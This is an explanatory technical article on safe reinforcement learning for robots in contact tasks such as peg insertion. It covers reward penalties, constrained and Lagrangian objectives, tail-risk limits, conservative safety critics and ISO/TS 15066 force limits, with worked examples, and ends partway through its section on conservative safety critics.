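# Conservative objectives, recovery policies and runtime shields for safe robot reinforcement learning in contact tasks

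## Why is trial and error dangerous for a robot that has to touch things?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each outcome, and gradually favours the actions that scored well. Robotics researchers use it for jobs that are hard to program by hand, such as plugging a connector into a circuit board. A bad try in a board game only loses the game, but here it can bend the pins, crack the board, strain the robot's wrist or pinch somebody's finger. In *Towards cost-effective and safe contact-rich robotic manipulation with reinforcement learning*, a review written with factories in mind, Parnada, Qu and colleagues (2025) say that high cost and safety concerns keep the method from being more widely adopted.

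Engineers limit the damage in three ways. They make the learning objective cautious, train a second policy that takes over when the risk is high, or add a layer that corrects dangerous commands before they reach the motors.

### Learning by trying

Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, a software package for training real robots, define the learning problem in the usual way. At each step the robot receives a state s, for instance a camera image together with the position of its gripper. It chooses an action a, such as the pose the gripper should move to next. A reward r follows, perhaps 1 when the connector sits in its socket and 0 otherwise, and the physics of the scene produces the next state by rules that the learning program does not have in advance. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

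r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and ten actions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 37 per cent of its face value. Mathematicians call the whole set-up a Markov decision process.

The value function Q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward the robot will collect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. After each step, the algorithm adds the reward just received to γ times its estimate for the next step, and moves Q(s, a) towards that sum. Q is little better than a guess for actions the robot has never tried, so the robot has to explore by adding randomness to its choices. Luo and colleagues trained policies for circuit-board insertion, cable routing and moving objects in 25 to 50 minutes each on a real arm. At ten actions a second, even 25 minutes allows 15,000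 actions, many of them partly random. Their stated requirements include a layer beneath the policy that is safe enough for a learner to explore with random actions.

Reward on its own has no separate place for damage. A designer can subtract points for a bent pin, but then has to decide how many successful insertions one bent pin is worth. The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps two accounts. Each step carries a cost c as well as a reward, and the task is to

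maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over many trials and d is the limit. Leave discounting aside and let a trial cost 1 if the contact force ever passes its permitted maximum, and 0 if it does not. A limit of d = 0.01 then allows one such violation in a hundred trials. It puts no ceiling on how hard that one blow lands. It is also a condition on the solution, and the algorithm may pass through many policies that break it on the way there, for example while Lagrangian training, the common method, is still adjusting the penalty it attaches to cost.

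### Tasks that cannot avoid contact

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), defines a contact-rich task as one that needs dynamic and sustained contact, with motion and force tightly coupled. This excludes steering around an obstacle, where the robot can finish without touching anything, simple pick-and-place, where the contact stays the same once the gripper has closed, and catching a ball, where the contact lasts only an instant.

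Insertion is the standard contact task, and wiping is another example. In *Learning Robotic Manipulation Skills Using an Adaptive Force-Impedance Action Space* (2021), the robot finds a spot on a surface, approaches it and presses with a commanded 10 N. Handing an object to a person is a less clear example because it is brief, but the robot and the person both hold the object for a moment, and the robot has to loosen its grip as the person takes the load.

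For mobile robots and arms in cages, safety has long meant keeping a distance, but a robot that kept its distance could not do a contact task. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Nguyen, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested insertion into holes with 0.02 to 0.1 mm of clearance, orders of magnitude less than the error in the robot's estimate of the hole's position. The robot has to land the peg on the rim and feel its way in. A policy penalized for every touch would score best by hovering above the hole forever. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a review of safety limits for robots that touch people, makes the same point about safety standards, which a robot can meet trivially by staying switched off. Safety in these tasks depends on how hard the robot touches, for how long and with how much energy.

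### Impact, sustained force and the virtual spring

A collision starts with an impact, a short spike in force whose height depends on the tool's speed and the mass behind it. If the robot keeps pushing, a sustained force follows, whose size depends on what the controller does. Energy links the two phases, because the tool's kinetic energy, ½mv², goes mostly into squeezing the part or the finger. But energy alone is a poor measure of harm. In Zanella and colleagues' comparison, the same energy causes sharp pain through a needle's point and almost none through a foam ball.

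Impedance control deals mainly with the sustained force. The controller makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper joined the gripper to its target position. The commanded force is roughly k_p·e + k_d·ė, where e is the distance to the target, ė is its rate of change, k_p is the stiffness and k_d is the damping. In free space, the spring pulls the gripper to the target. When a surface stops the gripper short, the spring keeps pressing it against the surface, and the force is greater the deeper the target lies inside the object.

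Nguyen and colleagues show this with a two-armed robot lifting a 1 kg box. They set each hand's target 7.5 to 17.5 cm past the face of the box. With ordinary joint control, the simulated palm force rose with every added centimetre, and at 17.5 cm the real arms shook violently and the lift failed. A learned layer that moves the targets back towards the surface kept the simulated force at or below 2 N throughout. The real robot had no force sensors, so the force figures come only from simulation, but the joint errors on the hardware followed the same trend.

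Softening the spring reduces the contact force but makes the robot less accurate. Luo and colleagues report that on their circuit board, a controller that is too stiff might bend the fragile pins, while one that is too soft struggles to move the part into place quickly. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the spring stiff and caps the error e at a limit Δ. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and a cap of 10 mm, the spring cannot press with more than 10 N, wherever the policy puts its target.

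The full bound in that paper adds a damping term, 2·k_d·Δ·f, where f is the control frequency. This term covers the case where the error flips from one extreme to the other within one control cycle. With a damping of 50 N·s/m and a 1,000 Hz controller, it alone comes to 1,000 N, so the bound is almost useless as a formal guarantee. The cap on the spring force is the useful protection, but it does not prevent a tool from arriving too fast.

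### A 2 kg tool meets a surface

Suppose a tool with an effective mass of 2 kg moves at 0.1 m/s towards a surface with a stiffness of 20,000 N/m. Effective mass is the inertia that takes part in the collision along the direction of contact, and it changes with the posture of the arm. Ignore damping, and let the motors add no push of their own. At the moment of deepest compression the tool has stopped and all its energy sits in the surface, so ½mv² = F²/2k. The peak force is therefore

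F = v·√(m·k) = 0.1 × √(2 × 20,000) = 20 N,

and the surface has given way by 1 mm. If the part tolerates only 15 N, the tool may arrive at no more than 0.075 m/s.

The force peaks after a quarter of an oscillation, (π/2)·√(m/k), which is about 16 ms. This time does not depend on speed, so a slower approach lowers the peak but leaves no more time to react before it. At 0.1 m/s, the force passes 15 N just 8.5 ms after contact.

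Learned policies are slow by comparison. The human-in-the-loop system sends a new target every 100 ms, the wiping policy every 50 ms, and the reflex layer of Nguyen and colleagues every 20 ms. With 100 ms between decisions, only about one touch in twelve falls within 8.5 ms of the next decision. In the other eleven, the robot exceeds the limit before the policy acts again. The tool can travel 10 mm in those 100 ms, ten times the depth of the whole compression.

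The low-level controllers under the 10 Hz and 20 Hz policies run at 1,000 Hz, so they complete about eight cycles before the force reaches 15 N. This gives limited protection, because stopping the tool within 8 ms requires an average of 25 N from the surface and motors combined, and the sensors and motors add delays. A fast controller can reduce the peak force, but safety depends mostly on limiting the tool's speed before contact.

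The frictionless calculation also underestimates the peak force if the motors keep pressing with a steady 5 N through the impact. The peak then rises from 20 N to nearly 26 N, and the permitted speed drops from 0.075 to about 0.043 m/s. Real damping in the part lowers the peak by absorbing some of the energy.

### Limits for contact with people

The usual reference for contact with people is ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with staff. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), lists the specification's force and pressure limits, along with the spring stiffness that represents each body region in tests. Contact is called clamped if the body part cannot get away and free if it can recoil.

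| Body region | Force limit, clamped (N) | Pressure limit, clamped (N/cm²) | Force limit, free contact (N) | Test spring (N/mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 110 | no higher value | 75 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 220 | 10 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 280 | 25 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 280 | 75 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 180–190 | 320 | 40 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 | 440 | 50 |

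Pressure limits also double for free contact, except on the head. An application fails if it exceeds either the force or the pressure limit, and the pressure limit is often harder to meet for a robot with a tool in its gripper. The 2 kg tool at 0.1 m/s would press a clamped hand with about 39 N, well inside the force limit. If the tool made contact through a pin end of 5 mm², the pressure would be roughly 775 N/cm², above even the doubled limit for any spot on the hand. This figure is approximate because a pin also sinks in more easily than a flat face.

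The specification turns force limits into speeds with the same spring model, as *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) sets out:

v ≤ (F_max/√k) · √(1/m_R + 1/m_H).

Here m_R is the effective mass of the robot and m_H is that of the body part. A hand or arm that can move away absorbs less energy, so the robot may move faster. The specification gives a forearm an effective mass of 2 kg, and under the formula the 2 kg tool may strike a free forearm at up to 1.6 m/s. For a clamped forearm, Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the body as immovable. The formula then reduces to the one for the fixed surface, and with the lower force limit the permitted speed falls to 0.57 m/s.

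The permitted force therefore depends on whether a contact counts as clamped, which is open to interpretation in the specification. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), an analysis of competing readings of the specification, describes a person briefly pinned by a robot that detects the collision and backs off. One definition makes this a free contact because it ends within half a second, while another makes it a clamped one, and the permitted force differs by a factor of two.

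The evidence for these limits is uneven. The pressure limits come from tests on 100 people and mark the third quartile of the pressures at which pain began. Taken literally, that means three in four subjects already felt pain at or below the limit. The force limits come from a survey of 180 publications and are meant to stay below the mildest recognised grade of injury. A later DGUV project report objects that the limits are based on literature and that nobody has verified them in experiments with people. This criticism is fair for the force limits and the factor of two, but less so for the pressure limits. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, an overview of the follow-up research, describes new impact tests whose results have gone to the standards committees for the next revision.

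The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the general safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the specification without changing the values, which are now in Annex M of Part 2. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British printing of that part, labels the annex "informative", meaning that it is not binding by itself. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) points out that the binding text still refers to the annex, and that the firm installing the robot must now measure contact forces and pressures. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", and only a complete application, with its tool, workpiece and program, can count as collaborative. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, meeting the standard has brought a presumption of conformity with the matching requirements of the EU's Machinery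 Directive since 7 September 2026.

This guidance was not written with learning robots in mind, and it fits them awkwardly. The 2017 DGUV guide calls for new measurements after a change of program, and a robot that keeps learning changes its program with every update. The guide also tells testers to disregard any limit on force or speed that is not a designated safety function of the robot, and such functions require fault-tolerant control hardware. On that reading, testers could not count a learned policy's gentleness as a safety measure. The standard does not cover robots in homes or healthcare, where handovers to untrained people would be most common.

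### Three places to intervene

For the tool approaching at 0.1 m/s with a 15 N limit, a designer can make the objective penalise every newton above 15, so that the policy learns to slow down before contact. This can be done with a penalty in the reward, a cost in a CMDP, or a value estimate that is more pessimistic where data are scarce. This approach needs no model of the surface, but the policy learns from violations, and if it trains on a real robot, the early violations involve real contact forces above the limit. The trained policy also may not let a user lower the limit for a more delicate part. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) finds that earlier learned insertion methods offered no way to specify and enforce a force limit during use.

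The second option is to add a separate recovery policy. A learned safety critic estimates how likely each of the task policy's actions is to end in a violation, and when the estimate is high, the recovery policy takes over and slows or lifts the tool. In the 2 kg example, it has to take over before contact, because a critic running at 10 Hz will usually miss the 16 ms after contact. The critic also needs examples of violations to learn from.

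The designer can instead leave the policy unchanged and correct its commands before they reach the motors. In the example, a shield could simply cap the approach speed at 0.075 m/s. Barrier functions are a more general way to compute such corrections, and passivity, which limits the energy a controller can put out, is a related but weaker safeguard. The speed cap works from the first trial, but only if the mass and stiffness used to set it are correct. On a surface of 80,000 N/m, four times the assumed stiffness, an approach at 0.075 m/s produces 30 N.

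### During learning and afterwards

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) distinguished accidents caused by a wrong objective from those that happen because a system with the right objective is still learning what its actions do. Their example of the second kind was a cleaning robot that experiments with mopping strategies and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. They called preventing such accidents "safe exploration". Zhang and colleagues similarly divide work on contact tasks into safe exploration, while the robot learns, and safe execution, once the policy is in use.

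A method can be safe during training but unsafe afterwards, or the reverse. A robot that breaks a part in each of its first fifty trials and none afterwards has a perfect record if the experimenters count only breakages after training. A robot that trains behind a shield may break nothing for weeks and still have a task policy that slams into surfaces without the shield. Violation counts therefore mean little without knowing which period they cover and which safety layers were switched on.

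Many groups train in simulation first, as Nguyen and colleagues did with virtual springs, planes and rails, so that the clumsiest trials hit nothing real. The danger then comes when the policy moves to the real robot. It learned with the simulator's contact stiffness, friction and delay, which may not match the real ones, so its first touch on the real part is again a trial with an unknown outcome.

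## What do penalties and cost limits in the objective achieve?

The simplest cautious objective takes a fixed number of points off the reward for each violation, such as a collision above the force limit. Suppose a successful insertion earns 1,000 points and a violation costs 250. Pushing harder would raise the success rate by 30 percentage points and the violation rate by 20. On average it changes the score by

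0.30 × 1,000 − 0.20 × 250 = +250,

so training will favour the harder push. At these prices one extra success pays for four extra violations, which is probably not what the designer had in mind when choosing 250. The push stops paying only once the penalty passes 1,500.

A penalty as large as 1,500 points can discourage the robot from attempting insertions early in training. Suppose a clumsy early policy inserts the part in 10 per cent of its trials and commits a violation in 30 per cent. With a 250-point penalty, it averages 100 − 75 = +25 points, slightly better than the zero it would score by hovering above the board. With the 1,500-point penalty, it averages 100 − 450 = −350. The robot has not yet discovered that it can insert the part gently, so it learns from these trials only to stay away from the board, and then no longer gets the practice it needs to find a gentle insertion.

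*Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zambelli and colleagues, 2019) trained a robot hand to press a block with at least 5 N. With only an impact penalty added to the task reward, the policies reliably got stuck avoiding all contact, because the hand incurred the penalty before it ever earned the reward. The paper addressed this by adding a bonus for impacts whose penalty the robot had failed to predict. The bonus faded out for hard impacts, so light touches were the most rewarding to explore. In *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025), doubling the weight on the force term was enough to make the robot's motion overly cautious.

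The penalty also has to measure the right quantity. Huang and colleagues penalize the rise in force from one reading to the next. With their settings, the robot loses 0.12 points for a jump of 1 N and 3.9 for a jump of 4 N, but it loses little for building up slowly to 20 N and nothing for holding that force. The contact-task survey by Zhang and colleagues lists limits on the size of the force, its rate of change and its impulse, which is force added up over time. The policy can also miss brief contacts. If the 2 kg tool from the earlier example bounces off the surface, the contact lasts about 31 ms, and a policy that reads the force sensor every 100 ms will miss roughly two touches in three. The cost should therefore use the highest force since the last decision.

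### How large a penalty has to be

In one setting, a large enough penalty will make the robot safe. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that failure can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a tool moving at 0.5 m/s, 1 mm above the board, has not hit it yet, but no realistic braking will stop it in time. The states from which the robot can still avoid failure forever form the largest safe set.

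Suppose that from a lost state the robot can collect at most B points before it fails, and that failure comes within T steps. Discounting shrinks the penalty p, but at least γᵀp of it remains, so the lost state is worth at most B − γᵀp. If staying safe is worth at least V, entering a lost state is the worse choice whenever

p > (B − V)/γᵀ.

The full formula adds a term for the reward on the step that crosses over. If the penalty exceeds this finite threshold, every optimal policy is safe and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. In theory, raising the penalty further does no harm.

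The minimum penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that earns reward while falling from a shelf and breaks when it reaches the ground. With their model's discount horizon set to one time unit, a fall lasting one unit requires a penalty of about 4.4, and a fall lasting three units requires 39. They advise penalising the earliest event in a chain that leads to failure. For an insertion, this could mean penalising excessive speed just before the tool hits the surface.

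The theorem describes only the optimal policy. During training, the robot runs thousands of imperfect policies that the theorem doesn't cover, and it learns about the penalty mostly by incurring it. Massiani and colleagues state that they do not address safety during learning. Their proof also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and it no longer holds when a neural network only approximates the value function. The first assumption is hard to meet in contact tasks. If the error in the hole's estimated position exceeds the clearance, there may be no policy that touches the part and is certain never to damage it. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to hurt performance in such cases, as the 1,500-point penalty did above.

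Soft actor-critic, a popular training algorithm, weakens the result further because it rewards the policy for keeping its actions partly random. An action's probability falls exponentially as its value drops, but never reaches zero. If the weight on randomness is 50, an action worth 250 points less than the best one is still 0.7 per cent as likely. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that no finite penalty then enforces safety exactly, although a large enough one comes arbitrarily close. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy's most likely action is safe. Rewarding randomness also steers the policy away from states with few safe actions and makes it more robust to noise. This steering could hinder insertion, because a peg inside a tight hole has few safe moves left.

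Massiani and colleagues also show that a fixed penalty works badly when the designer accepts some risk of violations. Suppose a gentle push succeeds in 60 per cent of trials with 1 per cent violations, a hard push succeeds in 90 per cent with 21 per cent violations, and the limit is 5 per cent. The best permitted policy pushes hard in one trial out of five, for 66 per cent success and exactly 5 per cent violations. No fixed penalty makes this the only optimal policy. If a success earns 1,000 points, the robot always pushes hard when the penalty is below 1,500 points and always pushes gently when it is above 1,500. At exactly 1,500, every mixture of the two scores the same.

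### Letting the penalty adjust itself

The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed penalty with one that changes during training. It starts from the CMDP and uses a new variable λ, the multiplier, to combine a policy π's expected total reward J_R(π) with its expected total cost J_C(π), whose limit is d:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The best policy within the limit is the one with the highest L when λ is chosen, for each policy, to make L as small as possible. If a policy respects the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the smallest possible L is J_R, reached at λ = 0. If a policy exceeds the limit, L falls towards minus infinity as λ grows.

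Both sides of this game are easy to compute. With λ held fixed, the term λd is a constant, and the policy faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. With the policy held fixed, L falls as λ rises whenever J_C exceeds d, so the opponent takes the step

λ ← max(0, λ + α·(J_C − d)),

where α is a step size. The algorithm runs some trials, measures the cost, adjusts λ, improves the policy under the new reward and starts again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violation, which rises while the robot is over its budget and can fall once the robot is safe.

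In the insertion example, suppose λ starts at zero, α = 1,000, and the policy responds perfectly to every change in λ. At first the policy pushes hard, and λ rises by 1,000 × (0.21 − 0.05) = 160 at each update. After ten updates λ passes 1,500 and the policy switches to the gentle push. This puts it 4 percentage points under the limit, so λ drops by 40 per update until it falls below 1,500 and the policy pushes hard again. The algorithm settles into a cycle of four gentle rounds and one hard one.

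Violations average exactly 5 per cent over the cycle, as required. But with 100 trials per round, the first ten rounds produce about 210 violations, when the limit would have allowed 50. An engineer who stops training at the wrong moment also gets a policy with violations in 21 per cent of its trials.

Real policies change gradually, which makes the swings worse. As Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, the multiplier adds up the amounts by which the cost has exceeded the limit. It therefore keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling, and peaks when the cost returns to the limit. The policy then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and the violations return. Convergence proofs usually assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so many policies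 may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

Stooke and colleagues damp the swings by also letting λ respond to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing. This markedly reduced violations in Safety Gym, a set of simulated test tasks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, object that the method adds settings to tune and often does no better than the plain update. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller that includes both updates as special cases, and tests it only in simulation.

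Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, add a penalty on the square of any excess over the cost limit, which takes effect immediately, while the multiplier is still adjusting. They trained a gear-assembly policy in simulation and ran it without further training on a real arm, where it succeeded more often and with lower peak forces. Their convergence theorem also covers only the end result of training.

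Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), from 2017, is designed to keep the policy within the cost limit at every update. It searches only among policies close to the current one, where a bound limits how far the reward and cost can differ from their estimates, and picks the best policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. In theory, each new policy then exceeds the limit by at most a small amount, but the cost estimate is noisy. With 100 trials, a true violation rate of 5 per cent can easily be measured as 3 or 7 per cent. Stooke and colleagues note that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in a Safety Gym comparison, with less computation. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, credit neither CPO nor the standard Lagrangian algorithms with a theoretical safety guarantee, during training or after it.

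### What an average hides

A policy that meets its cost limit exactly can still be dangerous, because the limit applies to an average. For example, if a part tolerates 15 N and the cost of a trial is the number of newtons by which its peak force exceeds 15, a policy can meet the limit on average while far exceeding 15 N in a few trials.

| Policy | Peak force in 100 trials | Average excess | Trials over the limit | Average excess in the worst 5% |
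|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 16 N in every trial | 1 N | 100% | 1 N |
| Erratic | 10 N in 99 trials, 115 N in one | 1 N | 1% | 20 N |

Both policies meet a limit of 1 N on average excess force, although the erratic one probably breaks a board every hundred trials. Limiting violations to one per hundred trials is no better here, because it rules out the steady policy, which barely presses too hard, and still allows the erratic one.

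The last column is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction β of trials. For a cost C it equals

CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/β }.

For the erratic policy with β = 0.05, the minimum is at ν = 0, where the CVaR is 1/0.05 = 20 N. A CVaR limit of 2 N would rule out this policy and allow the steady one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that added such limits to the Lagrangian method, where λ then sets the penalty on the tail instead of the average.

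Tail limits need more data because only the worst trials count towards them. The erratic policy has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without a hard blow, and its measured CVaR would then be zero. The robot has to strike at least one hard blow, and probably several, before it can learn that the tail is bad.

### Limits at every state

A limit on an average can also allow a hard blow within a single trial. Suppose the force limit is 15 N and the objective allows a total excess of 10 N, added up over the 100 steps of a trial. The robot may then exceed the limit by 0.1 N at every step or by 10 N at one. A state-wise limit rules out both by requiring the force to stay at or below 15 N at every step.

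Wachi and colleagues set out several versions between these extremes. One limits the probability that a trial contains any violation. This probability is hard to optimise directly, but it cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps per trial. Keeping that number at or below 0.01 therefore ensures that a trial has at most a 1% chance of containing a violation. The strictest version requires every step to be safe with probability one.

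A single multiplier works poorly for state-wise limits. The penalty for moving fast should be close to zero when the tool is 200 mm above the board and very high when it is 1 mm above. Using the same penalty at both heights makes the robot move too slowly in free space and too fast near the surface. Zhang, Yang and colleagues train a neural network to output a separate λ for each state. Such networks oscillate even more than a single multiplier does, because raising λ in one state also raises it in similar states that are safe, and later updates can lower λ where it still needs to be high. To stabilise the network, they add a penalty on the squared excess over the limit and train the network towards a calculated target value. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the multipliers converge and the resulting policy is safe and optimal.

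There may also be no policy that satisfies the limit at every state. If the friction and the position of the hole are uncertain, even the gentlest insertion will sometimes need more force than the part can withstand.

### Force limits in two insertion studies

He and Deng encountered such a boundary in *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*. Their simulated arm pushes a peg 30 mm into a tilted hole whose friction it cannot observe. Each training trial has its own force limit between 6.5 and 9 N, which the policy receives as an input. The main force penalty starts at 90 per cent of the limit and grows with the square of the force above that point. It subtracts 1 point from the reward per control step when the force is at the limit and 9 points when it is 20 per cent above the limit, while a successful insertion adds 5 points.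 Each policy trained for about 39 million control steps, equivalent to 180 hours of continuous insertion.

Across five training runs, the policy completed an average of 96.5 per cent of insertions, but only 85.8 per cent without exceeding the force limit. About one in nine completed insertions exceeded the limit despite the steep penalty. A controller with fixed stiffness settings completed 50.1 per cent within the limit.

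A version of the policy that was not given the force limit reached 82.4 per cent, and the difference from the full policy was not statistically significant. Another version, given the permitted range of controller settings but no force limit, scored highest at 89.3 per cent. Giving the policy the limit showed a clear advantage only at the tightest value, 6.5 N, where the full policy stayed within the limit in 36.9 per cent of trials and the version without this input in 3.1 per cent. At 5.5 N, below the training range, the full policy still completed most insertions but never within the limit. Contact 25 per cent stiffer than in training cut its compliant success to 32.5 per cent. He and Deng therefore say that they measured force compliance but do not guarantee it.

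*Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (Brown, Hollinger and Lee, 2026) uses no explicit force penalty. Too much force breaks the peg, so the robot fails and loses the reward it could still have earned. This loss is small early in training, when the robot would earn little, and grows as the robot improves. It may therefore discourage early contact less than a fixed penalty would.

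One study compared policies that command only positions with policies that can command either a position or a force in each direction of motion. In simulation, the force-commanding policies broke up to five times fewer pegs. The study also included more than 1,600 insertions on a real arm. When the estimate of the hole's position was very noisy, the force-commanding policies succeeded in 68 per cent of trials and the position-only ones in 33 per cent. Both kinds of policy faced the same consequence for breaking a peg, so the improvement came from the commands available to the robot and how it learned to choose between them.

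## What does a pessimistic estimate of danger add?

A penalty or a cost limit can steer the policy only if the algorithm can predict the harm an action will lead to later in the trial. When the tool starts its descent, a force sensor cannot show whether the descent will end in a 20 N blow, so the algorithm relies on a learned estimate. If that estimate is too low, a policy can appear to meet its cost limit while it keeps breaking boards, so pessimistic methods deliberately bias the estimate upwards.

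### Why the errors favour danger

Suppose a robot can choose among five approach motions, each of which ends in a violation in 10 per cent of trials. The learned estimates of this rate are right on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A policy trained to avoid violations picks the motion with the lowest estimate, which averages about 6.5 per cent. Choosing the lowest estimate therefore makes the policy underestimate the danger, even though the individual estimates are unbiased.

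Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, identify underestimated cost as a key cause of violations during training. They compared the cost estimates of CPO and of Stooke and colleagues' damped Lagrangian method with true costs averaged over 1,000 episodes, and found the estimates consistently too low. A low estimate also becomes the training target for the step before, so the error spreads backwards through the trial.

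Reward estimates err in the opposite direction. They tend to be too high, because the policy picks the action with the highest estimated value, and the error is worst for actions the robot has never tried. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that an ordinary learner corrects such a mistake by trying the action and seeing the result. A robot that underestimates danger would have to cause an accident to correct its estimate this way.

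*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) gives another reason why errors in cost estimates matter more than errors in reward estimates. Reward estimates only need to rank the actions correctly, so adding 100 points to every estimate doesn't change which action is best. But the algorithm compares cost estimates with a fixed limit, so if every estimate is 4 percentage points too low, a limit of 5 per cent lets through actions that fail in 9 per cent of trials.

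### The safety critic

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, a system for training real robots, use the standard definition of a safety critic, the learned estimate of how likely an action is to end in a violation. Let c be 1 at a step with a violation and 0 otherwise, and let the trial end at the first violation. Then

Q_risk(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …],

the ordinary value function with cost in place of reward. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties its value at one step to its value at the next:

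Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c)·γ·E[Q_risk(s′, a′)].

If the action causes a violation, its danger value is 1 and later steps don't count. Otherwise its value is γ times the expected danger of the next action. Training moves the estimate towards this target after every step, as it does for reward.

The tool descends at 0.1 m/s and hits the board with 20 N, above the 15 N limit. The first such trial gives the last action before impact a target of 1. Repeated updates then raise the estimates for earlier actions, which are 10 mm apart because the policy makes a decision every 100 ms. With γ = 0.95, the action 50 mm above the last one gets a value of 0.77 if the policy always continues downwards, and about half that if it brakes in time in every second trial. The estimate therefore depends on what the policy does next, and it becomes outdated when the policy changes.

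Discounting also makes the value smaller than the true probability of a violation. An action that is certain to lead to a violation 40 decisions (four seconds) later has a value of only 0.13. A designer who rejects actions with values above 0.2 would accept it, even with a perfectly trained critic.

### Low reward or high danger

The best-known pessimistic method in reinforcement learning does not estimate danger at all. Kumar and colleagues designed conservative Q-learning for offline training, in which a policy learns from recorded data and cannot try anything out. To the usual squared error of the value function they add a term that pushes values down for the actions the policy prefers and up for the actions in the data:

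α·(E_{a∼policy}[Q(s, a)] − E_{a∼data}[Q(s, a)]) + ½·E[(Q(s, a) − target)²].

When each action has its own table entry, one update sets its value α·(π/π_data − 1) below its target, where π and π_data are the probabilities of the action under the policy and in the data. If α is 10 points and the policy chooses a hard push in 30 per cent of cases, but the push makes up only 10 per cent of the data, its value ends up 20 points below its target. An action that the policy chooses half as often as the data do ends up 5 points above its target. Individual values can therefore still be too high, but Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, their method does not overestimate the average value of the policy's choices. On many benchmark tasks, it earned two to five times the reward of earlier methods.

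Conservative Q-learning steers the policy away from unfamiliar actions, but this doesn't make a robot gentle, because some unfamiliar actions are softer than the familiar ones. A hard push that appears often in the data and usually seats the connector keeps its high value even if it damages the pins. For safety, the estimate of failure risk also has to err on the high side. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the estimated safety cost and lowers the estimated reward of actions outside the data during offline training.

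### Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, turned the reward method into a safety method by reversing the sign of its extra term. Their loss is

α·(−E_{a∼policy}[Q_C(s, a)] + E_{a∼data}[Q_C(s, a)]) + ½·E[(Q_C(s, a) − target)²],

where Q_C is the estimated probability of failure. Training now raises the estimate for actions the policy prefers and lowers it for actions in the data. In a table, with their setting of α = 0.5, an action that the policy chooses twice as often as the data do would look 50 percentage points more dangerous in a single update. If the policy matches the data exactly, the two terms cancel and the pessimism disappears. The algorithm is thus cautious about what the policy is starting to do more often.

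Before each step, the policy samples an action and the critic estimates its danger. If the estimate exceeds a threshold ε, the algorithm draws another action. It makes up to 100 draws and carries out the one with the lowest estimate, even if that estimate is still above the threshold. Selecting the lowest estimate favours actions whose danger is underestimated, which brings back some of the bias that the loss removes. If 100 proposals were all 10 per cent dangerous and their estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the lowest estimate would average about 2.5 per cent. Errors for similar actions tend to be correlated, so the real effect is smaller, but the pessimism still has to be strong enough to outweigh it.

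The threshold changes after every round of training:

ε = (1 − γ)·(χ − V̂),

where χ is the tolerated failure rate and V̂ is the rate measured in the previous round. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a measured rate of 1 per cent, ε is 0.0002. If the measured rate rises above 3 per cent, ε becomes negative. No probability can pass such a test, so the robot always takes the least dangerous of its 100 proposals. The algorithm also starts in this mode, because it initially sets V̂ equal to χ.

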